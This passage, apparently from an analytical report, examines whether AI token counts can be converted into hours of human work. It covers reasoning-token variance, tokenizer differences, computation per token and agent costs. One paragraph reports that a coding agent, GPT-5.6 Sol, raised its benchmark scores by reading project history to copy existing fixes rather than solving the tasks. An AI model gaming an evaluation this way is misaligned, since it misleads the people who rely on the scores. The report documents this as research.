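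Both versions report reversals as large as 28-fold. In the first version, this figure comes from comparing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran with its extended reasoning switched off. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 and Haiku cost $7.84. Going by the costs listed in that version, Haiku is involved in 25 of the 55 reversals. Among the seven models that did reason, 30 of 189 comparisons were reversed, or 16%. Sixteen of those 30 were between models with nearly the same listed price, either Gemini 3.1 Pro at $14 and GPT-5.2 at $15.75 or Gemini 3 Flash at $3.50 and Kimi K2.5 at $3.60. The other 14 would surprise a careful buyer, and some are large. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost six times as much as GPT-5.2, although its listed price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's.

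To find out whether reasoning caused the reversals, the researchers set its cost to zero. They recomputed every bill as

cost without reasoning = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × (output tokens − reasoning tokens))

and ranked the models again. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.563 to 0.873 between listed price and actual cost. On MMLU-Pro the reversals fell from nine to two. The raw totals point the same way, with 208.7 million reasoning tokens for Gemini 3 Flash across all the benchmarks and 24.2 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

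The test shows which part of the bill changes the ranking, but it does not show how the answers would have changed if the models had reasoned less. The later version replaces it with a method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among several contributors. Each contributor's share is the difference it makes when added, averaged over every possible order of adding the contributors. The new method again identifies reasoning tokens as a main cause, now along with the number of steps a model takes in its environment, which can differ tenfold on the same query.

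Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and, as Moon notes, analysed cost separately from quality, so some of the more expensive models may have given better answers. Better answers can't explain the difference in cost in their worked example, an AIME problem about a lottery, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash used much the same method and both reached the correct answer, 116.

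| | Reasoning tokens | Visible answer | All output | Cost of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 461 | 562 | 1,023 | 1.4 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11,749 | 586 | 12,335 | 3.7 cents |

The visible answers differ by 24 tokens, but one solution used 25 times as many reasoning tokens as the other. At about 500 tokens a minute, the human thinking speed Epoch AI used, the two solutions would count as two minutes and 25 minutes of human work.

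Token counts also vary when the same model answers the same question repeatedly. The researchers ran each AIME problem six times with an identical prompt on GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The most extreme ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The later version of the paper still gives 9.7 as the maximum.

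This variation makes the cost of a single question hard to predict. In the first version, a forecast based on the length of the prompt did almost no better than guessing the model's average cost every time, and one based on similar earlier questions reduced the error by only 23%. The total cost of thousands of questions is much easier to predict, because long and short runs average out. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash does not average out, and this kind of difference is what makes k unstable.

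### What the extra reasoning buys

Reasoning is clearly useful. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that one small model, Qwen-4B, was 77.1% accurate with reasoning switched on and 53.0% accurate with it off, and used 4.5 times as many tokens when reasoning. The doubts are about whether a model that already reasons benefits from being told to reason more.

Wani and colleagues compared neighbouring effort settings of the same models. The token multiples below follow from their efficiency scores, which divide the change in accuracy by the growth in generated tokens.

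| Model | Benchmark | Change in effort | Tokens multiplied by about | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | medium to xhigh | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | medium to xhigh | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to xhigh | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | high to xhigh | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond (science) | high to max | 2.7 | −1.7 |
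| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (mixed, very hard) | high to max | 1.6 | +2.4 |

Both drops in accuracy are small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 1.7 points is about three questions, and chance could account for that. Wani and colleagues think the drops are consistent with overthinking, in which a model that already has the right answer goes on to generate spurious alternatives. The table doesn't establish this, but it shows that accuracy can stay almost flat while token use doubles or triples. The type of task matters more than its nominal difficulty. Switching reasoning on brought the largest gains per token in mathematics, where each step depends on the one before. It brought little gain on tests of recall, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

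Sun and colleagues tested whether models at a higher effort setting still solve the tasks they solved at a lower one. They ran eight models on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond and two agent benchmarks, changing only the effort level. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling solved a net 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at xhigh, losing eight tasks and gaining five.

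These losses are weaker evidence than they look, because each agent task ran only once per setting. On another benchmark, with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. The researchers therefore don't claim that more effort makes a model worse at any given task, and they say that higher effort usually raises the total number of tasks solved. Their related finding that agents use more tokens on easy tasks at higher effort is more solid, because it does not depend on a few tasks switching between solved and unsolved.

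That comparison included only tasks that a model had solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not increase its success rate. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software repair tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because the agent took about twice as many steps. OpenAI's guide says that its models use fewer tokens for simpler tasks. This can be true at any one effort level even if the same simple task costs several times as much at a higher level.

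Part of the gain from higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro also came from looking up existing fixes rather than solving the problems. The original test environment included each project's history, where an agent could find the actual fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

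Turning reasoning off does not solve the problem. In the agent tests, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning averaged 21.5 calls per always-solved task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. A better policy was to start at the lowest effort and switch to the highest only after a check showed the first answer was wrong. This matched or beat the success rate of constant top effort for every model and benchmark, with median savings of 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA. The policy needs a reliable check, and it gets a second attempt that the fixed setting does not. Even so, savings of that size mean that many of the tokens used at top effort went to questions that a short run would have answered.

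### Newer models and harder problems

Many newer models do the same work with less reasoning, so long reasoning is not always necessary. The figures that Tunguz collected from vendors include a 25% drop in tokens from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, even though the newer model's responses were 24% longer. Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67% more per token than the Sonnet model it was compared with, but it used roughly a quarter as many tokens, which cut the price of a $1 task to $0.40. These are companies' claims about their own products, and not every new model uses fewer tokens. Opus 4.7 used more than Opus 4.6. But a drop of three quarters with no loss of quality is strong evidence that much of the earlier reasoning was unnecessary.

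The main objection is that long reasoning on a hard problem is real work, as a long calculation is for a person. There is also good evidence for this. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive skills, the number of tokens used on a task rises roughly exponentially with its difficulty for essentially every model. Moon's AIME results suggest that the extra tokens can help solve more problems. With effort left at the default, Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems at 21.6 cents a call, while GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.3 cents. If Fable's two extra solutions were not luck, a customer who needed them might reasonably pay nine times as much per call. But the same customer would also pay the higher price on the 28 problems that the cheaper model got right.

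So within one model at one setting, reasoning length is a fair guide to which problems are harder, but a much poorer guide to how many human hours they represent. If tokens grow exponentially with difficulty and human time grows more slowly, k is larger for hard problems than for easy ones, and a value of k measured on easy work will overstate the hours behind hard work. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) gives a reason to expect a mismatch. People and models both deliberate longer on harder items, but on any given item they follow opposite rules about when to stop, with people tending to disengage and models continuing. The minutes a person spends before giving up and the tokens a model spends persisting both reflect the problem's difficulty, but dividing one by the other does not give a rate of work.

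## The text, computation and reasoning behind one token

When we say that Gemini 3 Flash used 25 times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.2 on the same lottery problem, we treat Google and OpenAI tokens as the same size. Any difference in size hardly matters when the gap is 25-fold, but it could explain all of a 30% gap. Anyone who wants a single k for all providers has to assume that there is no difference.

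### One text, many token counts

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 English news sentences using the tokenizers of seven model families. Six tokenizers produced between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens. The seventh, which Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 share, produced 84,000, roughly 60% more. Anthropic does not publish this tokenizer, so Serval used its token-counting service. Anthropic describes the service's counts as estimates, but an error of 60% is unlikely. A price of $10 per million tokens at Anthropic is therefore comparable to about $16 per million elsewhere for the same English text. OckBench reported a maximum difference of 10%, which fits the first six tokenizers but not Claude's.

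The spread between tokenizers also depends on the kind of text. Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and found that the most and least compact differed by 20 to 50% on essays, technical papers, web pages and Python code, and by about 100% on digits and emoji. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer. The rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token roughly holds for common English vocabulary, but words picked at random from a dictionary yield only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token.

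Differences between languages are larger still. Serval also counted professional translations of the news sentences and divided each total by the same tokenizer's total for the English originals:

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o and later) | Alibaba Qwen3 | Google Gemma 3 | Mistral | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
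| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 | not measured |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 | not measured |

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that measures tokens per character on a different set of sentences, reports a similar pattern. Google's tokenizer produces at most 3.4 times as many tokens per character as it does for English, while those of Mistral and NVIDIA produce 10 to 13 times as many for the same languages. An analyst who measured k on English text would conclude that a Hindi help desk running on Qwen3 did 4.56 times the work of an English one sending the same messages.

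Providers also change their tokenizers. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi takes 4.78 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-4. Serval's figure for that tokenizer's successor is 1.61. The two studies used different texts, but their figures for Mistral's tokenizer are close (1.79 and 1.84), so most of the drop probably comes from the change of tokenizer.

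Anthropic documented a change in the other direction when it released Claude Opus 4.7. The same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on its content, at the same price per token. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville examined usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many models, and found that costs rose by 12 to 27% except on short prompts. The tokenizer may not explain all of that increase, because Anthropic says the new model also reasons more at higher effort levels. The 47% rise in token use that Tunguz lists for Opus 4.7 may also combine both effects. If the tokenizer accounted for a factor of 1.35, the model was writing only about 9% more text. However, Anthropic reports that token use improved on its internal coding evaluation.

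### The computation in one token

To generate a token, a model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic consists of two operations per parameter, the figure Epoch AI used in its estimate for OpenAI. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's latest models, describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and a Flash version with 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

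The rest of the arithmetic depends on the context, meaning everything the model has read and written so far. In a step called attention, every layer compares the new token with each earlier one. Leaving out a small term for choosing a word from the vocabulary, the accounting in *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on using language models to interpret heart recordings, gives for each new token

operations = 2P + 4 × L × d × T

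Here P is the number of active parameters, L the number of layers, d the number of values the model uses to represent a token internally, and T the number of tokens in the context. The formula assumes that a cache holds the results for all earlier tokens.

Two hypothetical models have 49 billion and 13 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's, but use ordinary attention. The larger has 60 layers and d = 7,000, and the smaller has 40 layers and d = 4,000.

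| Tokens in context | Larger model, operations per token | Smaller model, operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 billion | 27 billion |
| 100,000 | 266 billion | 90 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1,778 billion | 666 billion |

A token in the bottom left cell takes 67 times as much computation as one in the top right. The smaller model working on a long document uses nearly as much computation per token as the larger one answering a short question. Epoch AI's range of 100 to 600 billion operations per token covers only the first term of the formula, so for agents with long histories it is probably too low, and the number of tokens Epoch AI derives from OpenAI's chips is probably too high.

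The size of the overestimate depends on the model's design. DeepSeek compresses the stored context so that each new token needs fewer comparisons. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro performs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters.

Caching makes an even bigger difference. Suppose an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens writes 500 more. If the history is not in the cache, the larger model in the table must first process all of it, which takes well over a hundred times as many operations as writing the 500 tokens. If the history is in the cache, the model skips that arithmetic, although the chips still store the results and read them back from memory. The usage record can show 100,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens in both cases, with only the split between fresh and cached input differing.

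Tokens that take the same number of operations can also take different amounts of chip time. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) models the time a chip spends on each token as the longer of two durations, one for the arithmetic and one for reading the parameters from memory. Requests that run together share one read of the parameters, so when there are too few to keep the arithmetic units busy, halving their number doubles the chip time per token. In a simple version of the model, for short contexts, running at the highest achievable speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as running at the lowest cost.

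### Reasoning inside a single step

A model can also work out part of a problem before writing the first word of its answer. When asked for the capital of the country whose currency is the yen, it can identify Japan in its middle layers and write only "Tokyo". *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models compute and transform such intermediate results layer by layer before producing any output.

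Researchers at Anthropic found a way to read some of these intermediate results as words. Their method, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies patterns inside a model that make it more likely to say a given word later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the method picked up "halfway" and "done" during the count, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. When they suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

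A model can do only a limited amount of computation this way, because its number of layers is fixed. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit on a puzzle equivalent to following an object through a list of rotations, where each result depends on the one before. Small models that wrote down no intermediate results could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Models that wrote down the result after every rotation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 rotations.

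He and colleagues then tested larger open-weight models on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. They let each model reason in full, replaced the reasoning with filler, and made the model answer at once. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points, so the content of the reasoning matters. The models still solved 13 to 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most. They may have recalled some of these answers, since the problems have long been public, and recall isn't evidence of reasoning within a step. The rotation puzzles are better evidence because the researchers generated the lists at random.

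How much work is behind a short answer therefore depends on the task. Sorting messages into categories or pulling a name out of a document may need no written steps, and He and colleagues argue that a reasoning model gains nothing by writing them. A long chain of dependent calculations needs written steps however the model was trained. For tasks in between, a deeper or better trained model can do in one step what another writes out over several hundred tokens, so measured in tokens it does less work for the same answer.

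Some researchers are trying to replace written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal values back into itself. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such methods typically use around ten hidden steps, whereas written reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, concludes that compact internal states can preserve much of the value of long written reasoning. The results of He and colleagues imply that this can't work for every task, because a fixed number of hidden steps has the same limit as a single step. Where it does work, a provider that switched to it would report far fewer tokens while its customers got the same answers.

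### Do weights make tokens comparable?

The most direct way to make tokens comparable across models is to weight them by computation, but the weighted totals would measure resources rather than work. Going by active parameters alone, a V4-Pro token would count as 3.8 V4-Flash tokens, so if both models fixed the same bug in the same number of tokens, V4-Pro would get credit for almost four times the work. Improvements in efficiency would count as losses, so a customer who moved a million-token job from V3.2 to V4-Pro would appear to get 73% less work per token. The weights would also miss reasoning inside a step, since the arithmetic for one token in a given context is the same whether the model is finishing a stock phrase or working out which country uses the yen.

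The price of reaching a fixed level of performance is a more promising weight. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use it in *Measuring the AI Economy* to estimate how fast AI output is growing in the United States. They convert projections of data centres' electricity use into hours of chip time, and then into spending at the rental rate for each type of chip. They estimate that the country spent $90 billion on AI computation in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, and they attribute half to inference and half to training and research.

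To convert spending on inference into output, they estimate how much the cost of the same performance falls each year. They sort the models on OpenRouter into tiers by benchmark performance and track the lowest price per million tokens in each tier from month to month. On average, that price falls 97% a year, or 35-fold. But benchmark responses have also become about 2.2 times as long each year. A batch of answers that cost $100 would cost $2.86 a year later at the new token price, but about $6.30 with the extra length, a fall of 94%, or roughly 16-fold. Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, so output grew about 39-fold. Without the correction for length, it would have appeared to grow about 85-fold.

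Training output grew about ninefold, because computation tripled and better algorithms made each unit nearly three times as productive. Korinek and McKelvey weight inference and training by their share of spending and find that quality-adjusted AI output grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or about 24-fold each year. They also calculate an "AI GDP", which treats AI as an island economy that sells its services and buys electricity and labour. In real terms, it grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025.

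This calculation multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens in an answer to get a price per answer, so the token cancels out. The result is an estimate of how many answers of a given benchmark quality the spending could have bought. This solves the problem of verbosity, but only by measuring results, and on tests rather than on the work customers wanted.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain and that customers may use needlessly powerful models for simple tasks. They base the equal split between inference and training on anecdotal evidence. Their method also assumes that providers' profit margins stayed stable and that the growing length of benchmark answers is typical of everything people ask. Because the price data cover input tokens, the method also assumes that output prices changed at the same rate. The estimate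 applies the price of the cheapest model in each tier to all spending, although many customers pay for more expensive models.

The choice of benchmark scale alone can greatly change such estimates. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, fitted to thousands of benchmark results. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell about 7% a year when tracking each model's own price, and about 40% a year after adjusting for capability. All of the adjusted fall comes from the capability score, because the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly.

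Zhu then removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated gain in capability roughly halved under two of three statistical treatments. So two sets of benchmarks can rank models almost identically and still give very different estimates of how much better one model is than another, which is what an output index has to measure.

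If Korinek and McKelvey's calculation used Zhu's 40% price decline instead of their 97%, and kept their correction for length, inference output in 2025 would grow less than twofold instead of 39-fold. The two price measures cover different periods, and Zhu's follows the whole range of models while theirs follows only the cheapest in each tier, so this isn't a correction of their result. But the 24-fold growth figure does depend heavily on how the price index was built.

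Converting an index of this kind into human-equivalent hours would require one more step, because the index measures growth from a base year, not hours. A 24-fold increase in benchmark-quality answers means a 24-fold increase in human hours only if people would have needed the same average time per answer in both years. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim this, and their data contain no measurements of human time.

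## Token use by agents across runs, models and tasks

An agent's token total depends on the route it takes to an answer and on how much it writes. The software around the model, called the harness, resends the whole history to the model at every step. If the agent spends a few steps on a dead end, it writes that text once and then re-reads it at every later step.

### How re-sent history adds up

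Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task. At each step it writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. The model reads 10,000 tokens at step 1, 12,000 at step 2 and 48,000 at step 20. With P tokens of starting text, g tokens of growth per step and n steps,

total input = n × P + g × n(n − 1) / 2

For 20 steps, the total is 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens, of which only 48,000 are new and 532,000 are repeats. The second term grows roughly with the square of n, so doubling the number of steps about quadruples it.

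Caching lowers the price of repeated tokens but not their number. A provider can reuse its earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one (*Silent and Costly*, 2026). Agents usually meet this condition because they only add text at the end. The costs below use the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and assume that the provider charges $12.50 per million tokens to write new input to the cache and $1 per million to reuse it at each later step.

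| Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 5,000 | $2.15 | $0.76 |
| 20 | 580,000 | 10,000 | $6.30 | $1.63 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 20,000 | $20.60 | $3.97 |

With caching, the 20-step run costs $0.60 for new input, $0.53 for repeated input and $0.50 for output. Going from 20 to 40 steps multiplies output by 2, input by 3.4 and the total cost with caching by 2.4, so the measured growth in work depends on which of the three is used. Providers also price repeated input differently. Anthropic charges the same as OpenAI for Claude Mythos 5.1's fresh input, cache writes and output, but $0.25 instead of $1 for cached tokens, which would reduce the cost of the 20-step run to $1.23.

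In long sessions, rereading the conversation history can make up most of the cost. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, a company blog post, breaks down one real coding session that cost $12.93. Cached reads made up half the cost by the time the history reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end.

A harness can avoid this growth by sending the model less text. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) calculates that a conversation growing by 500 tokens a turn uses about 6 times as many input tokens over 100 turns as one capped at 4,000 tokens a turn, and 13 times as many over 200 turns. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system that gives its model a fresh summary at each step instead of the full history.

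But cutting text out of the history can lower the token count and raise the bill. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) points out that the provider can reuse its stored computation only up to the first token that differs. Suppose the agent in the example deletes the 1,500-token tool result from step 2 just before step 20. The 32,000 tokens that followed it must then be written to the cache again at the writing rate, which costs an extra 37 cents. The deletion saves 0.15 cents a step, so it would pay for itself after about 245 more steps.

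### Repeated runs and different models

The best evidence on how much agents' token use varies comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, each with the project's code and tests that a correct fix must pass. Eight models attempted every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, and all of them ran in the same harness, OpenHands, which re-sends the full history.

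On average, an agent's task took 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single code-reasoning question. Input tokens accounted for most of the gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers divided each run into phases, from setting up and exploring the code to fixing, testing and closing. Cached reads accounted for the most tokens and dollars in every phase.

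When one model attempted one task four times, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, similar to the spread Chen and colleagues found in repeated answers to mathematics problems. Token use differed up to 30-fold between runs of the same task. It also varied more from run to run on tasks that used more tokens on average.

Between two attempts at the same task, the one that uses more tokens is not reliably more successful. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at a task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second-cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the attempts by output tokens instead, accuracy fell among those that used the most. In the expensive attempts, agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more often. These are correlations, and they don't show that a larger token budget would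 hurt, because an agent that gets lost will probably both run long and fail.

Models differ in token use even when they get the same results. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. All eight models solved 230 of the 500 tasks, and the ranking by token use stayed much the same on those, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences. The models that used more tokens viewed and edited more files, and about half of those actions repeated an earlier one on the same file.

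All eight models failed another 100 tasks, and they generally used more tokens on these than on the 230. The increase was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep exploring and retrying.

Other studies also found that failed runs use more tokens than successful ones. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran four coding agents on 404 bugs that each needed changes in several places. They report that failed repairs used 33% to 440% more input tokens than successful ones. The difference was smallest for OpenAI's Codex, which used 92,000 tokens in successful repairs and 122,000 in failed ones, and largest for Google's Gemini CLI, which used 1.2 million and 6.7 million. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers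 newer models, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful run by the same model in the same harness. Agents fail more often on harder tasks, which also take longer, so failure is not the only cause of the difference. Still, a token-based measure would count more work in a typical failed run than in a typical successful one.

This variation is also hard to correct for in advance. Bai and colleagues asked the models to inspect each task and predict how many tokens they would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and every model tended to underestimate its use, especially of input tokens.

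### Tokens and the time a person would need

The study's most important result for human-equivalent conversion concerns SWE-bench Verified's difficulty ratings, which are experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a professional developer: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Only three tasks were rated at more than four hours, so Bai and colleagues combined the last two groups into one of 45 tasks rated at more than an hour. If tokens tracked human work, tasks with higher ratings would use more tokens.

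They do, but only loosely. The researchers measured the match with Kendall's τ, which compares tasks two at a time. A pair agrees if the task with the longer rating also used more tokens, and disagrees if it used fewer. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The result was 0.32, which corresponds to about 66% of pairs agreeing and 34% disagreeing. The exact shares depend on how one treats the many pairs with the same rating. Either way, knowing which of two tasks would take a person longer lets one guess which used more tokens about two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance.

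The groups also overlap. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Five of the 45 tasks rated over an hour (11.1%) used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes. A developer may need an hour to understand code that the model already knows from training, and an agent may read dozens of files to make a fix that takes a person five minutes.

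These overlaps set a minimum for how much the conversion factor k, the number of tokens per hour of human work, varies. If the ratings are right, the long tasks take a person at least an hour, so if they use T tokens on average, their average k is at most T. A task that takes a person under 15 minutes and uses more than T tokens has a k of more than 4T. The factor therefore varies at least fourfold within one benchmark and one type of work. If the long tasks take two hours and the short one takes ten minutes, it varies at least twelvefold.

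If a company measured k on the long tasks and applied it to a ticket of the second kind, it would credit the agent with more than two hours of human work for a fix that would take a person ten minutes.

Many of the errors from using a single factor cancel out over thousands of tasks, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. But the relationship between rated difficulty and token use was far from linear, so a shift towards longer tasks would change the average k. The ratings are also imperfect estimates of human time, and more accurate times might match token use better. Luck in individual runs is a weaker explanation for the mismatch, because the researchers averaged token use over the four attempts.

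### The same problem in four programming languages

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems to solve in each of Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. The agents could see all the tests and were told to submit as soon as their program passed them. The researchers used a statistical model with a separate baseline for each problem, so that the estimates compare languages on the same problem. The table shows each language's output tokens as a multiple of Python's.

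| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Only Gemma's figures for Java and Rust are statistically indistinguishable from 1. Success rates varied little between languages, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

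Program length does not explain the differences in token use between languages here. Across the three open-weight models, the median OCaml solution was 272 tokens long, about the same as in Java (276) and shorter than in Rust (303). Yet the median OCaml run produced 6,706 output tokens, compared with 2,972 for Java and 2,548 for Python. The final program was under a tenth of the output in every language.

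The agents used the rest of their tokens to reach the final program. When Gemma was stuck on an OCaml problem, 92% of its failed versions did not compile, and it often resubmitted code identical to an earlier failure. On one problem it kept the same algorithm, repeated itself 14 times, and passed every test once it identified the type error that had stopped the program from compiling. In Python, Gemma often wrote a correct program on its first try and then kept revising it. It used a median of 1,820 tokens before its first correct version and 3,628 after it. GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 42 tokens after its first correct Python program.

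Agents re-send their history at each step, which magnifies these differences. Gemma's median output was 2.1 times as high in OCaml as in Python, but its median input was 8.9 times as high (84,781 tokens against 9,558), because each failed attempt added steps and each step re-read the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues report output tokens as their main measure because caching makes this re-reading cheap.

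Whether this changes k depends on which programmer the agent is compared with. A programmer who rarely writes OCaml would also be slower in it, so some of the agent's extra tokens would match extra human time. For an experienced OCaml programmer, the extra tokens caused by the agent's difficulty with the language would match no extra human time.

### Changing the harness

Even when the model, the task and the language are fixed, token use can vary with the harness. Two coding agents built on the same model may differ in their instructions, their tools and what they keep in the history. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Liu and Han also reran models in the same harness with nothing changed, to see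 how much of any difference was due to chance.

On the 45 tasks rated as taking over an hour, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as a rerun. Switching model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best, but some performed better or worse with particular models. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

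Costs differed much more between harnesses for some models than for others. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code, the most expensive harness, cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, the cheapest. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 45 tasks, the three harnesses cost within 8% of one another, so the choice of harness may have little effect on cost for the strongest models.

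The formula for re-sent history explains much of the pattern. The fixed text that a harness sends at every step, P in the formula, is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 steps, that text alone adds up to 1.66 million input tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps there and 104 in Claude Code. If the history grew at the same rate in both harnesses, the 37 extra steps would outweigh the smaller fixed text once each step added more than about 360 tokens.

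The size of the harness effect differs in other comparisons. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold gap between OpenCode and another harness, Goose, over 50 tasks, with success rates at most 8 points apart. That gap looks suspiciously large, and the harnesses may be counting different things. With one model, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task at an average of 18 turns, or under 1,600 tokens a turn, which seems too few to include much re-sent conversation history.

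### Subtracting the waste

If much of the variation is waste, one could try to remove the waste and convert what remains. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, developed a method for doing this. They recorded runs of six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on software, customer-service and general tool-use tasks. A separate language model then marked text that the agent could have left out: restated information, repeated look-ups, padding, and detours that proved unnecessary.

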